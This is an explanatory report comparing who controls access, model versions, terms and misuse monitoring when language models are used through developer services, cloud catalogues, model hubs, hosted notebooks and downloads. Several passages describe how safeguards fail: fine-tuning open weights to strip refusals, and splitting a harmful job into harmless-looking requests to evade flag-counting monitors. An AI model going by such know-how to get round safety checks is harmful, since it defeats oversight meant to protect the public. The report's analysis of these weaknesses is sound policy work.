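# Language models on cloud catalogues, model hubs and hosted notebooks: who controls access, updates and misuse monitoring

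## How a language model reaches its users

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots, coding assistants and automatic summaries depend on language models. Often one organisation, the developer, trains a model and another runs it on its computers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google offer models from many developers through catalogues in their cloud services: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Model Garden. Hugging Face operates a model hub, a site where anyone can upload and download models. Google Colab is a hosted notebook, a web page that runs the visitor's own code on Google's computers.

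A host is an organisation that stores a model, runs it or offers it for download. A customer is a person or company with an account at the host, and may have its own end users, such as shoppers who type into a store's chatbot. Each party's control over the model depends mostly on who holds the model file and who operates the machine that runs it.

### Weights, prompts and classifiers

A language model is stored in a file that contains its weights, which Google Cloud defines as the numerical values in a neural network that represent what the model learned from its training data. The smaller of the two models that OpenAI released for download in August 2025, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion weights. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run it without anyone's permission. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets the public download the weights, usually under a licence. Developers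 often keep the training data and training code private, so Google Cloud reserves the term "open source" for models that include those too.

Running a model means loading its weights into a processor's memory and feeding in a prompt. The prompt contains the text a user submits, and often standing instructions or documents that an application has looked up and added. The program computes an output piece by piece. Running the model does not change the weights, and according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, models are stateless and store no prompts or outputs. Any record of a conversation therefore comes from the software around the model, and whoever operates that software decides whether to keep one.

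Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to follow the hospital's report format, or an attacker might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

A safety classifier is a separate automated system, usually smaller than the model, that labels prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement of the company's safety practices, says that its classifiers on Bedrock process both the prompt and the output and assign each a type of harm and a level of confidence. Bedrock can then block the text, or Amazon can use the scores to look for recurring misuse. A user who downloads only the model's weights gets any refusals trained into them but not the classifier, which stays on the operator's machines. OpenAI publishes a pair of open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard,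 that classify text under a written policy the operator supplies, but the operator has to install them.

### The developer's own service

The simplest route is the developer's own service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or the programming interface (API) through which Anthropic offers its Claude models. The model's weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and the user receives only text. The developer grants access, runs the model, can technically read every prompt and output, and can replace one version with another.

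This arrangement can look like a cloud catalogue. *Claude Platform on AWS* (November 2026 version), from Anthropic, describes a service that customers access through an AWS account. AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill. Anthropic operates the software that runs Claude and is the data processor, the party that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. For customer workspaces created since 18 September 2026, the service also runs on AWS's computers. AWS nonetheless says, in an undated comparison for start-ups, that the service's data is outside AWS's security boundary. As far as control over the model goes, the customer is using Anthropic's service.

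### A managed endpoint in a cloud catalogue

A managed endpoint is an address where customers send prompts to a model that someone else runs. The customer picks a model from a catalogue and pays by the amount of text. AWS runs the models on Bedrock and has designed the service so that no prompts or responses pass through the models' developers.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, as it stood in June 2026, the Bedrock team owns and operates one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each AWS Region (a group of data centres in one area). An account here is an isolated part of the cloud with its own permissions. After the developer delivers its model to AWS, AWS makes a deep copy of the developer's software for running and training the model and puts it in the deployment account. Customers' prompts go to this copy. The developer has no access to the account, so it cannot see the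 prompts, the outputs or Bedrock's logs.

Customers cannot inspect the separation between model developers and Bedrock, so they have to rely on AWS's account of it. Anthropic, one of the developers kept out, lends that account some support by also describing AWS as the operator and data processor for Claude on Bedrock.

Developers still have some influence. Amazon wrote in 2023 that it may share aggregated and anonymised classifier figures with them, and that a customer who repeatedly breaks a developer's acceptable use policy (its list of forbidden uses) may lose access to Bedrock. Some developers also require human review of traffic as a condition of offering a model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff do this review and the developer still receives nothing. An older assurance in AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, that no human has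 access to prompts and outputs, therefore no longer holds for every model. The deployment account prevents access by the developer but not by AWS.

Microsoft runs many of the models in Foundry in a similar way. It hosts each model, acts as data processor and does not share prompts or outputs with the developer, though it may share the customer's contact details and usage volume. A customer who fine-tunes a model there gets exclusive use of the result but cannot download it. The developer sets the price and licence terms, and Microsoft gives access only to customers whose billing account is in a country where the developer offers the model. By default, Microsoft screens prompts and outputs with a content filter, which the customer can switch off.

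Claude is an exception within the same catalogue. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options, one on Microsoft's Azure machines and one on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic operates the service in both. Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag is stored for Anthropic to review. The developer therefore checks a company's traffic when it uses Claude through Foundry, whereas the host does so on Bedrock, and the catalogue's name doesn't show which arrangement applies.

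### A self-deployed model from the same catalogue

Catalogues also let customers deploy a model on machines they rent. Google Cloud notes that the same open model may appear in its Model Garden both as a managed API and for self-deployment. AWS offers managed endpoints through Bedrock and self-deployment through SageMaker JumpStart.

In JumpStart, AWS manages the storage area that holds the weights, and SageMaker copies them onto the customer's rented machines. The customer chooses the type of machine and, according to AWS's *Deploy a Model*, the security settings: an access role (which determines what the deployment may reach), a private network and encryption keys. The model runs in a container, a sealed package of software, which cannot make outside network calls once it has started. A separate process beside it passes prompts in. This isolation matters because a model package could contain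 code that sends data elsewhere. Microsoft warns that it does not scan every model in its catalogue for such vulnerabilities, and advises customers to use private networks.

The host still owns the hardware. It knows which account is using which machines and for how long, and it can close the account. To read the prompts, it would have to enter the customer's own computing environment, which is different from checking traffic on a service the host runs itself.

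Newer products divide these tasks less clearly. In a preview of Foundry's "managed compute", as Microsoft described it in June 2026, the customer brings or selects the weights, but Microsoft chooses the processors, owns the software that serves the model and automatically updates it on live deployments. Each deployment also produces counts of calls and, for chat models, of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Customers who deploy a model themselves may not control its weights either. Google Cloud sells licences to deploy some developers' proprietary models in the customer's own project, but the customer cannot export the weights.

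### A hosted notebook

A notebook host supplies a computer, and the user chooses the model. The user writes or pastes code into a web page, and the host runs it on a machine assigned to the user for the session, often with a free graphics processor. If the code downloads weights from a hub, they stay on that machine until the session ends.

The notebook host can technically observe the account, the code and the processor load. Because it does not operate the model, it has no endpoint of its own where it could filter prompts the way Bedrock does. It controls use by setting general rules on what users may run and by ending sessions. The developer plays no part once the weights are on the hub.

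### A download to one's own machine

When a user downloads a model from a hub, the weights are stored on the user's disk and run on the user's processor. The hub can log which account or internet address downloaded which file. It can also offer gated models, which users can download only after requesting access or accepting terms. After the download, neither the hub nor the developer has any technical control over the user's copy.

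OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections afterwards or revoke access. Businesses that want the protections of OpenAI's own services would in some cases have to rebuild them. Because a developer cannot recall a released model, it has to test the model before release. OpenAI simulated an attack by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biological and chemical harm and for cyberattacks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this fine-tuning, the model stayed below the level that OpenAI's risk framework labels "High". This is OpenAI's assessment of its own model, and it covers the fine-tuning methods of August 2025.

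Hubs and catalogues overlap, so the website alone does not show how a model reaches its user. The Hugging Face hub also runs models for visitors on request, which amounts to a managed endpoint, and Microsoft lets customers download the files of open models from its Foundry catalogue.

### One model by four routes

The smaller of OpenAI's two models, gpt-oss-20b, shows the differences between routes well because little else varies. OpenAI doesn't offer it in ChatGPT or through its own API, which leaves four routes. The licence (Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification) and OpenAI's short usage policy apply on all four.

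On Bedrock, the customer needs only an AWS account in good standing. AWS at first asked customers to enable the model before using it, but *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (AWS, 2025) announced the end of that step two weeks after the launch. A programmer can keep using OpenAI's software library by pointing it at an AWS address with an AWS key, as AWS (2025) demonstrated in its launch post. The prompts then go to AWS instead of OpenAI. AWS may check them for abuse and suspend the customer. Flagged traffic is stored for OpenAI's proprietary models but not for gpt-oss-20b, according to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

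In SageMaker JumpStart, the customer selects gpt-oss-20b, picks the type and number of machines, and has a private endpoint after a few minutes. On Bedrock, the customer chooses neither the machines nor the software that serves the model. In its launch post, AWS promised users of both services "complete control over their infrastructure and data", which is roughly accurate for JumpStart but not for Bedrock.

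A user can load gpt-oss 20B in a hosted notebook with a few lines of code. In *Run OpenAI gpt-oss 20B in a FREE Google Colab*, Pedro and VB install some libraries, restart the session and load the model by its Hugging Face name. The model fits on a free machine because OpenAI trained it in a compact format that stores most weights in about four bits each. The user also writes the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, and Pedro and VB use theirs to tell the model to answer only in riddles.

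ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025) reported that the smaller model, once downloaded, can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory; the larger model needs a single processor with 80 gigabytes. The model's page on Hugging Face gives the commands for starting a private server and links to the hosted notebook sites Colab and Kaggle. OpenAI receives none of the prompts unless the user chooses to send them.

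The table below shows, for each route, who has power over the user and over the version of the model the user gets. The managed endpoint has two rows because its operator varies.

| Route | Who can refuse the user | Who can read the prompts | Who can change the version | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Managed endpoint, host operates (most models on Bedrock) | Host; developer through its terms | Host, within its retention rules | Host, from what the developer delivers | Host |
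| Managed endpoint, developer operates (Claude in Foundry) | Host and developer | Developer; traffic enters through the host's address | Developer | Host or developer |
| Self-deployed model | Host; developer if it sells the licence | Customer; host only by entering the customer's compartment | Customer; host may update the serving software | Customer; host by closing the account |
| Hosted notebook | Notebook host; hub if it gates the model | User; notebook host technically | User | User; notebook host by ending the session |
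| Download | Hub or developer, before the download only | User | User | User; others only through the courts |

Whoever operates the service largely controls model versions. New Claude features reach Bedrock on AWS's release schedule, while Foundry retires Claude models on Anthropic's timetable.

When a host suspends a customer who uses an open-weight model, it also does little beyond cutting off access to its own service. If AWS suspends someone who uses gpt-oss-20b on Bedrock, that person can download the same weights from Hugging Face. A suspended Claude customer can't download the model's weights, so to keep using it they need another host, or Anthropic itself, to accept them.

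Each kind of evidence on how companies use these powers has a gap. Contracts and documentation record what a company reserves the right to do, and their wording can change within weeks. Controlled tests show only how a service responded to particular prompts on particular days. Researchers can count uploads and removals on model hubs, but they cannot see what happens to a model after someone downloads it. Most published cases of misuse and withdrawal are ones that a company or a journalist chose to disclose. Laws set out duties but do not show how well anyone enforces them, and the strength of theoretical arguments depends on their assumptions about attackers, hosts and developers.

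## Contracts and licences: who may use a model

A company that calls a model through Amazon Bedrock accepts AWS's terms and usually the model developer's, and it may pass both on to its own customers. For example, *Third Party* (2026), a page of extra terms from the software company Hyland, makes customers who use models through Bedrock subject to the AWS Service Terms and any terms the model's developer has added. When an office worker types a question into Hyland's software, a chain of contracts links the developer to AWS, AWS to Hyland, and Hyland to the worker's employer.

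### How the terms stack

A customer needs a valid email address and a means of payment to open an AWS account. The Customer Agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, including what end users do, unless AWS's breach caused it.

In the May 2026 version of its Service Terms, AWS classes other developers' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", and a customer who uses one also accepts its developer's terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* collects those terms on one page. According to the June 2026 version of that page, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Cohere each sold their own models on Bedrock, and AWS sent the invoice. AWS sold the Qwen models, which Alibaba's cloud company develops, and for these it added only a link to each model's licence file on Hugging Face.

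A developer's terms can incorporate its other policies; for example, Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, dated August 2025, include its Usage Policy and its Supported Regions Policy, which covers the countries and regions it serves. Customers must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. Anthropic can change the terms on 30 days' notice, which it can give by posting the new version online, so a customer can become bound by a new rule without signing anything or hearing from AWS.

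Model developers' terms also cover the customer's end users. Under Cohere's terms, a breach by any user counts as a breach by the customer, who must report it and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting that user off. The customer's own developers may call the model directly, but everyone else must use the customer's application.

Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, sets further conditions, which Microsoft reproduces in its model-specific terms for Foundry (June 2026 copy). Customers who build the models into an application must bind their end users to an agreement, a use policy and a privacy policy that protect Black Forest Labs at least as well as the original terms do. They must also filter or review outputs and monitor their users for abuse, which a small firm with an image app may not have the staff to do.

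A cloud provider's terms can conflict with a model developer's. AWS lets customers benchmark its services if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test, but Cohere forbids customers to use its models for benchmarking or competitive analysis. If a researcher wants to test a Cohere model on Bedrock, Cohere's stricter rule probably applies, because AWS requires customers to follow Cohere's terms when they use the model.

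### Who can suspend whom

If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or AWS's terms, it normally notifies the customer and gives them two business days to remove it. After that, AWS may disable the content or, if it cannot, suspend the service. It can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens the service, or if a government orders it to.

Anthropic reserves broader rights in its Bedrock terms. It may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that:

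- the customer or any of its users has broken the Usage Policy, the Supported Regions Policy or the ban on building competing products;
- someone is attacking the service, or there is a risk to it;
- the law forbids Anthropic to serve the customer, or doing so would become materially more expensive.

Anthropic may also suspend a customer when one of its own suppliers cuts off something the service needs. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the cause is gone, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Either side can end the contract without giving a reason, though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice.

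On Bedrock, Anthropic does not run the model or see the prompts, so it would have to learn of a breach from someone else and presumably ask AWS to cut off the customer's access. AWS has reserved the powers it would need. It may check traffic for breaches of developers' policies as well as its own, and its Service Terms let it share information about a customer's use of a model with the developer, but not the customer's content. In Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude and can detect a breach and act on it without the host's help.

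End users have the weakest position. If Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects that an end user has broken the terms, the customer must end that person's access immediately. Microsoft's terms give the end user no way to appeal. If the customer breaks the terms, its licence to use the models ends automatically.

A customer can also lose access without doing anything wrong. AWS may at any time discontinue Claude Platform on AWS, the service that Anthropic operates and customers access through an AWS account, and promises notice only "where practicable". Cohere warns customers that the host may change the marketplace in ways that affect their access, and disclaims responsibility for such changes.

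### Foundry: models Microsoft answers for, and Claude

Microsoft divides its catalogue by who sells each model. In an April 2026 overview, it counted more than 1,900 models, most of them from partners and the wider community. The others are "Azure Direct Models", which Microsoft hosts, supports, reviews against its responsible-AI standards and sells under its own Product Terms. They include OpenAI's models.

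Microsoft decides who may use an Azure Direct Model. Under the June 2026 access rules, every Azure customer may use such a model unless Microsoft has designated it a "Limited Access Service", in which case customers must meet Microsoft's criteria. Customers can switch off the content filter themselves on many of Foundry's managed endpoints, but they need Microsoft's approval to do so for models sold by Azure. Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply for that approval.

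Microsoft names xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs as third-party beneficiaries, so these developers can enforce their terms against a customer even though they have no contract with that customer. Microsoft also attaches extra terms to Mistral's models but does not name Mistral as a beneficiary. Microsoft still operates the endpoint, so a developer that wants a customer cut off has to persuade Microsoft or take legal action.

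Claude is unusual in the partner group because Anthropic is the data processor. Claude in Foundry ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, as a preview, until mid-2026, when Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* announced the option of hosting on Azure. Anthropic remained the data processor after this change. In its own announcement, Microsoft named Anthropic as the party that guarantees the level of service. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic is also the seller.

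The choice of hosting affects which models and features a customer can use. Anthropic offers every Claude model in Foundry on its own infrastructure, but only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Azure. When a model has both options, the default is Azure.

Some customers refuse this arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, published in July 2026, quoted a Reddit user who works with a large Dutch bank. The user said the bank does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because Anthropic is the processor and no option keeps the computation in Europe. The article also quoted LinkedIn comments from other practitioners who found OpenAI's models on Azure easier to get approved. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but they suggest that the processor's identity can determine whether a regulated company uses a model at all.

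Published terms may also be incomplete. In April 2026, Meyer (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Clarification Need*, whose rules governed the data Anthropic retained from Claude customers in Foundry. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff answered that several agreements applied together: Anthropic's data-processing and service terms, Microsoft's data-protection terms for the platform, and commercial agreements between the two companies, which might contain non-public provisions. The exchange predates the Azure-hosted option, but customers still cannot read private agreements between host and developer.

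### Google's catalogue and Bedrock

In Google's Model Garden, Anthropic's terms also govern Claude. *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a thread on Google Cloud's community forum, describes how customers requested access at the time of the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic released in 2024. A customer filled in a request form with its Google account and project ID, Google passed the relevant details to Anthropic, and Anthropic reviewed the request. A forum reply of that age is weak evidence of today's procedure, but it shows that a host can leave the decision about who may use a model entirely to the developer.

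On Bedrock, each developer keeps its own use policy, and the differences matter most to customers in sensitive work. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for public-sector customers, lists law enforcement, surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing among the uses on which developers' limits differ. Some limits are absolute, while developers can grant exceptions to others. A police force that wants to analyse threatening messages may therefore find that one model's policy permits the work, another's forbids it, and a third's requires the developer's approval. AWS advises customers to check the policy before starting any engineering work.

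The table compares how these arrangements treat a new customer.

| Model and catalogue | Who runs it | Terms on top of the host's own | Step before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on Bedrock | AWS | The model's licence | None beyond an AWS account |
| Cohere's models on Bedrock | AWS | Cohere's terms and use policy | None beyond an AWS account |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | Anthropic's terms and policies | One-time usage form |
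| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft's product terms for OpenAI's models | None, unless Microsoft limits access |
| Llama or Grok sold by Azure | Microsoft | Conditions that Meta or xAI can enforce | None, unless Microsoft limits access |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's terms and policies | Accept marketplace terms and state an industry |
| Claude in Google's Model Garden | Google | Anthropic's terms | Request form that Anthropic reviewed (2024) |

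### Forms, countries and owners

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that all models on Bedrock's managed endpoints would be open by default to users in AWS's commercial Regions. The exception is Anthropic's models, for which customers must still submit a usage form once before they first call Claude. According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, the company also retired the page where customers had enabled models one by one. Customers' administrators, rather than AWS, now make most everyday decisions about who may use which model, and they can block staff from a particular model through their ordinary AWS access controls.

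Claude in Foundry has stricter access conditions. In June 2026, Microsoft required a paid Azure subscription and a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells the models. It excluded student and free-trial accounts, start-ups paying with credits, subscriptions bought through Microsoft's resellers, and enterprise accounts in South Korea. Such lists change quickly. Six months earlier, Microsoft had also excluded enterprise accounts in Singapore.

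A customer who meets these conditions may still have to wait. InfoQ quoted two practitioners who had to request computing capacity for Claude through a form and hope for approval, even after Microsoft declared the service generally available.

Regional rules usually depend on where the customer is. Microsoft checks the billing country and warns that Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy may also apply. In September 2025 Anthropic began barring any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported places such as China, wherever the company operates. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore be barred even if its billing country is supported.

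An ownership rule is harder to apply than a country rule because an invoice address does not reveal a parent company. Anthropic has a contractual right to ask customers for proof of identity, but AWS keeps the account records for Bedrock customers. The rule's effect on Bedrock therefore depends partly on what AWS shares with Anthropic and what customers declare.

Anthropic applies the tightest admission rule to its Mythos models. In a support answer from June 2026, Microsoft described Claude Mythos 5 and an earlier preview version as gated. Anthropic alone decides who gets them and gives priority to defensive cybersecurity work, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. An Azure customer who meets every other condition for Claude still needs Anthropic's separate approval. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's Foundry guide lists three Mythos releases, all with limited availability.

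Approved customers also have to sign in to Mythos through Microsoft's identity system. Other Claude models accept an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Signing in ties each request to an account that an administrator can disable, which probably makes it harder for people Anthropic has not vetted to use an approved customer's access.

### Licences for open weights

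For an open-weight model, the licence replaces most of these contracts. It permits use of the weights and can set conditions. Some licences, such as the Apache 2.0 licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, set very few.

A developer can ask for much more, as Meta does for its Llama models. Microsoft's terms for Llama 3 and Llama 4 in Foundry require a customer to get Meta's express permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the previous month. People living in the European Union, and companies with their principal place of business there, may not use multimodal Llama models (those that handle images as well as text). Customers may not use any Llama model for weapons, military purposes, espionage or other activities that risk death or injury. They must also display "Built with Llama" on a related web page or in their product documentation.

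The European restriction applies to the customer but not to its end users. A French consumer may use an American company's product that contains a multimodal Llama model, although a French company may not call such a model in Foundry.

Meta could check some of these conditions from outside, because it can look for the "Built with Llama" label on a public website and few companies have 700 million monthly users. It cannot see what a private user asks a downloaded model to do, so the bans on weapons and espionage, which matter most for safety, are the hardest to check.

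With no traffic to check, a developer learns of a breach only if the user publishes something, a witness reports it or an investigator finds the model on a seized computer. Even then, the developer has to identify the user and persuade a court to act.

The same model can carry different restrictions depending on where a customer gets it. AWS forbids customers to extract the weights of any model from Bedrock, with no exception for open-weight models. A customer therefore may not extract the weights of gpt-oss-20b from Bedrock, but can download the same weights from Hugging Face and run them under OpenAI's licence.

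### What studies of use policies have found

Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions on use. A use that one developer permits may breach another's policy, which creates a problem for anyone who builds on several models. Klyman also found that developers used their policies to keep out competitors as well as to prevent harm, and rarely disclosed how they enforced them.

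Klyman's count is two years old, but current contracts still combine the two purposes. Anthropic, Cohere and Black Forest Labs all forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, in the same documents that ban harmful uses. A suspension under these terms could therefore protect the public or the developer's market, and an outsider who sees only the suspension cannot tell which.

Enforcement is also hard to observe. Anthropic's Bedrock terms require it to make reasonable efforts to notify a customer whose access it suspends, but they do not require it to publish how many customers it has suspended or why.

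## Platform documentation on misuse monitoring

AWS, Microsoft and Google all publish documentation on abuse monitoring, in which they check traffic for uses that the host or the model's developer forbids. The process is similar on each cloud. A classifier labels the prompt and the answer as they pass through. If a label suggests misuse, the host may keep the text, run more automated checks on it, let an employee read it, write to the customer and then cut off access. The companies apply different steps to different models, and AWS rewrote its rules twice in 2026 because of conditions that Anthropic attached to a new model.

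### Checks while the model answers

In the 3 June 2026 copy of its abuse-detection documentation, AWS reserved the right to run its classifiers on any model on Bedrock, including those that customers have fine-tuned there. AWS can use the classifier scores alone to detect that an account has repeatedly triggered the same classifier, without keeping the prompts.

AWS treats images of child sexual abuse more strictly. It may look for them with classifiers or hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. AWS can block the request and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects such reports. The November 2026 copy adds that AWS may store and review the flagged material to decide whether it is illegal.

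In May 2026, Microsoft said that it runs a system alongside the content filter on its Azure Direct Models to detect signs of repeated abuse. When the system detects them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. The filter can therefore block a single forbidden prompt without anyone looking at it afterwards.

Google also runs safety classifiers, and investigates further if they detect suspicious activity. Developers can add their own checks. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in June 2026, it explained that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 when Anthropic's safeguards catch a risky prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health.

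### What the hosts store

For most models on Bedrock, AWS stores no prompts or outputs for abuse monitoring. The 4 November 2026 copy of its documentation lists exceptions for two developers. AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check it again. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. If Bedrock routes a request to another Region to find spare computing capacity, the stored traffic stays in that Region.

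Microsoft's automated reviewers do not store the text they check. Text that may need a human reader goes into a separate store, partitioned by customer, in the part of the world where the customer set up its Foundry resource. It is stored there even for "Global" deployments, where the model may run anywhere. The May 2026 documentation gives no storage period.

Google sorts models into three groups, according to the 23 November 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For most of its own models, Google stores prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days in the region the customer chose. Customers with a master agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms, are exempt from this storage by default. In August, Google Cloud offered other customers a form to request an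 exemption, but by November the form was no longer in the documentation.

In November, the second group contained one model, a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google may log the model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but keeps the logs inside the customer's cloud environment. Google also converts the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that a computer can compare, and analyses patterns of use.

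Google calls the third group "Advanced AI". It covers Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It also covers recent Opus and Sonnet models when customers use them in Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work. Google logs all prompts to these models and their responses for up to 30 days.

A customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project before using Advanced AI. The addendum lets Google store the text outside the customer's account and overrides the customer's earlier choices, so a master agreement does not seem to exempt the customer here. A developer can agree to exempt approved projects. Google does not use the customer's own keys to encrypt the logs in any of the three groups.

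### Who may read the text

At Microsoft, AI models do the first review and people step in where necessary. The reviewers are authorised Microsoft employees who can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They call up each request by its ID from a secured workstation after a manager has approved access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there.

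Customers with a Microsoft account team can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". If Microsoft approves, it ends human review and stops storing text for that purpose. Automated checks may still run on each request as it arrives. If they find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. A customer can confirm the setting in its subscription's technical properties, where "ContentLogging" reads "false", but it cannot inspect Microsoft's data store to check that no text is being kept for review.

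Google allows authorised employees to assess flagged prompts. It does not claim a right to human review for its own frontier group if the customer has a master agreement. For Advanced AI, the addendum permits human review "as necessary" by staff who need to know.

In November, the human review that some developers require on Bedrock applied only to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. AWS's abuse-detection documentation limits this review to flagged traffic, but its data-retention documentation says AWS may review data on any request to these models. A cautious customer would assume that any request may be reviewed.

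### Notice and suspension

When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask about the use. If the customer doesn't answer or doesn't comply, AWS may suspend the customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock. A company could miss the email and lose access if its account still lists the address of an employee who left.

Google's staff may also ask the customer for clarification. If the customer fails to address the problem, or the abuse is severe or recurring, Google may suspend or end the customer's access to the AI platform or to Google Cloud services generally. A company that also keeps its website and databases on Google Cloud could therefore lose access to those too. Microsoft may slow down the customer's traffic or suspend its account or subscription. None of the three companies describes a way to appeal in its monitoring documentation.

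### One prompt through three clouds

OpenAI's proprietary models are now on all three clouds, so comparing them across hosts shows how much the host matters. Suppose an engineer at a small firm pastes in the firm's login code and asks for a working attack on it. A classifier flags the request as possible hacking, but the model answers. The firm accepted each cloud's standard online terms and has no exemptions.

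| Cloud | What the host stores | Where | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | The flagged prompt and answer | With AWS, in the Region that processed them | Up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Microsoft Foundry | The prompt and answer, if selected for human review | With Microsoft, in the customer's geography | Not stated | Automated systems, then authorised Microsoft staff |
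| Google's Model Garden | Every prompt and answer | With Google, outside the customer's account | Up to 30 days | Automated tools, then authorised Google staff |

The Microsoft row follows the May 2026 documentation and the other two follow the November versions.

If the engineer then asks the model to translate a lunch menu, Google stores that request as well, whereas AWS has no reason to keep it. Storage also depends on the model. AWS would have stored nothing if the engineer had sent the first prompt to gpt-oss-20b on Bedrock, and Google could have kept that prompt for 90 days if it had gone to one of its ordinary models.

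### Why most flags can be false

The engineer in this example did nothing wrong, and the same may be true of most flagged users. As an illustration, suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The classifier flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000. The host has roughly 10,100 flags, and only about 1% of them are true. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

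share of flags that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is 0.00001, *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001. The result is low because harmful requests are so rare. Perfect detection would add just one true flag. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would help far more, because it would leave only about 100 false flags, and about half of all flags would then be true.

An employee who read 200 flags a day would need about 50 working days to read the original 10,100. This workload probably explains why Microsoft uses automated reviewers first and takes only a sample, and why AWS asks customers for information before it suspends them.

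A host can identify misuse more accurately by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 200,000 accounts that send 50 each, two accounts sent all the harmful ones, and the host investigates only accounts with at least three flags. Both guilty accounts would almost certainly be investigated, along with about four innocent ones flagged by chance, so about one in three investigated accounts would be guilty. This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms are random, whereas a security company's legitimate work would trigger the classifier repeatedly.

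A host can count flags without storing any prompts, because it needs only the classifier's scores. Counting fails if an attacker splits a job into requests that each look harmless, since there may be no flags to count. To find that kind of attack, the host has to analyse the text of many requests together.

In their monitoring documentation, AWS, Microsoft and Google describe the checks they say they run but publish no detection or false-alarm rates. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat this calculation with real numbers.

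### How Claude Fable 5 changed Bedrock

On 3 June 2026, AWS still described Bedrock's abuse detection as fully automated. AWS said that no person reviewed prompts or outputs, and that Bedrock neither stored them nor shared them with developers. Six days later, AWS launched Claude Fable 5, and customers had to accept different rules to use it.

Bedrock now had retention modes, which let customers set how much of their traffic AWS could keep and who could see it. Fable 5 required the `provider_data_share` mode. In its launch post, AWS told customers that Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review, and that once they opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

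In its documentation of 16 June, AWS wrote that it shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic, and that they would be retained for up to 30 days. Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 were available only in this mode, and Bedrock blocked requests from accounts set to zero data retention. Opting in did not cause AWS to share traffic to older Claude models with Anthropic.

The rules had changed again by 1 September. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of AWS's announcement, describes a new mode, `aws_review`, for the next version of the model. AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days. Amazon's own staff carry out the human review, and Anthropic does not receive the text.

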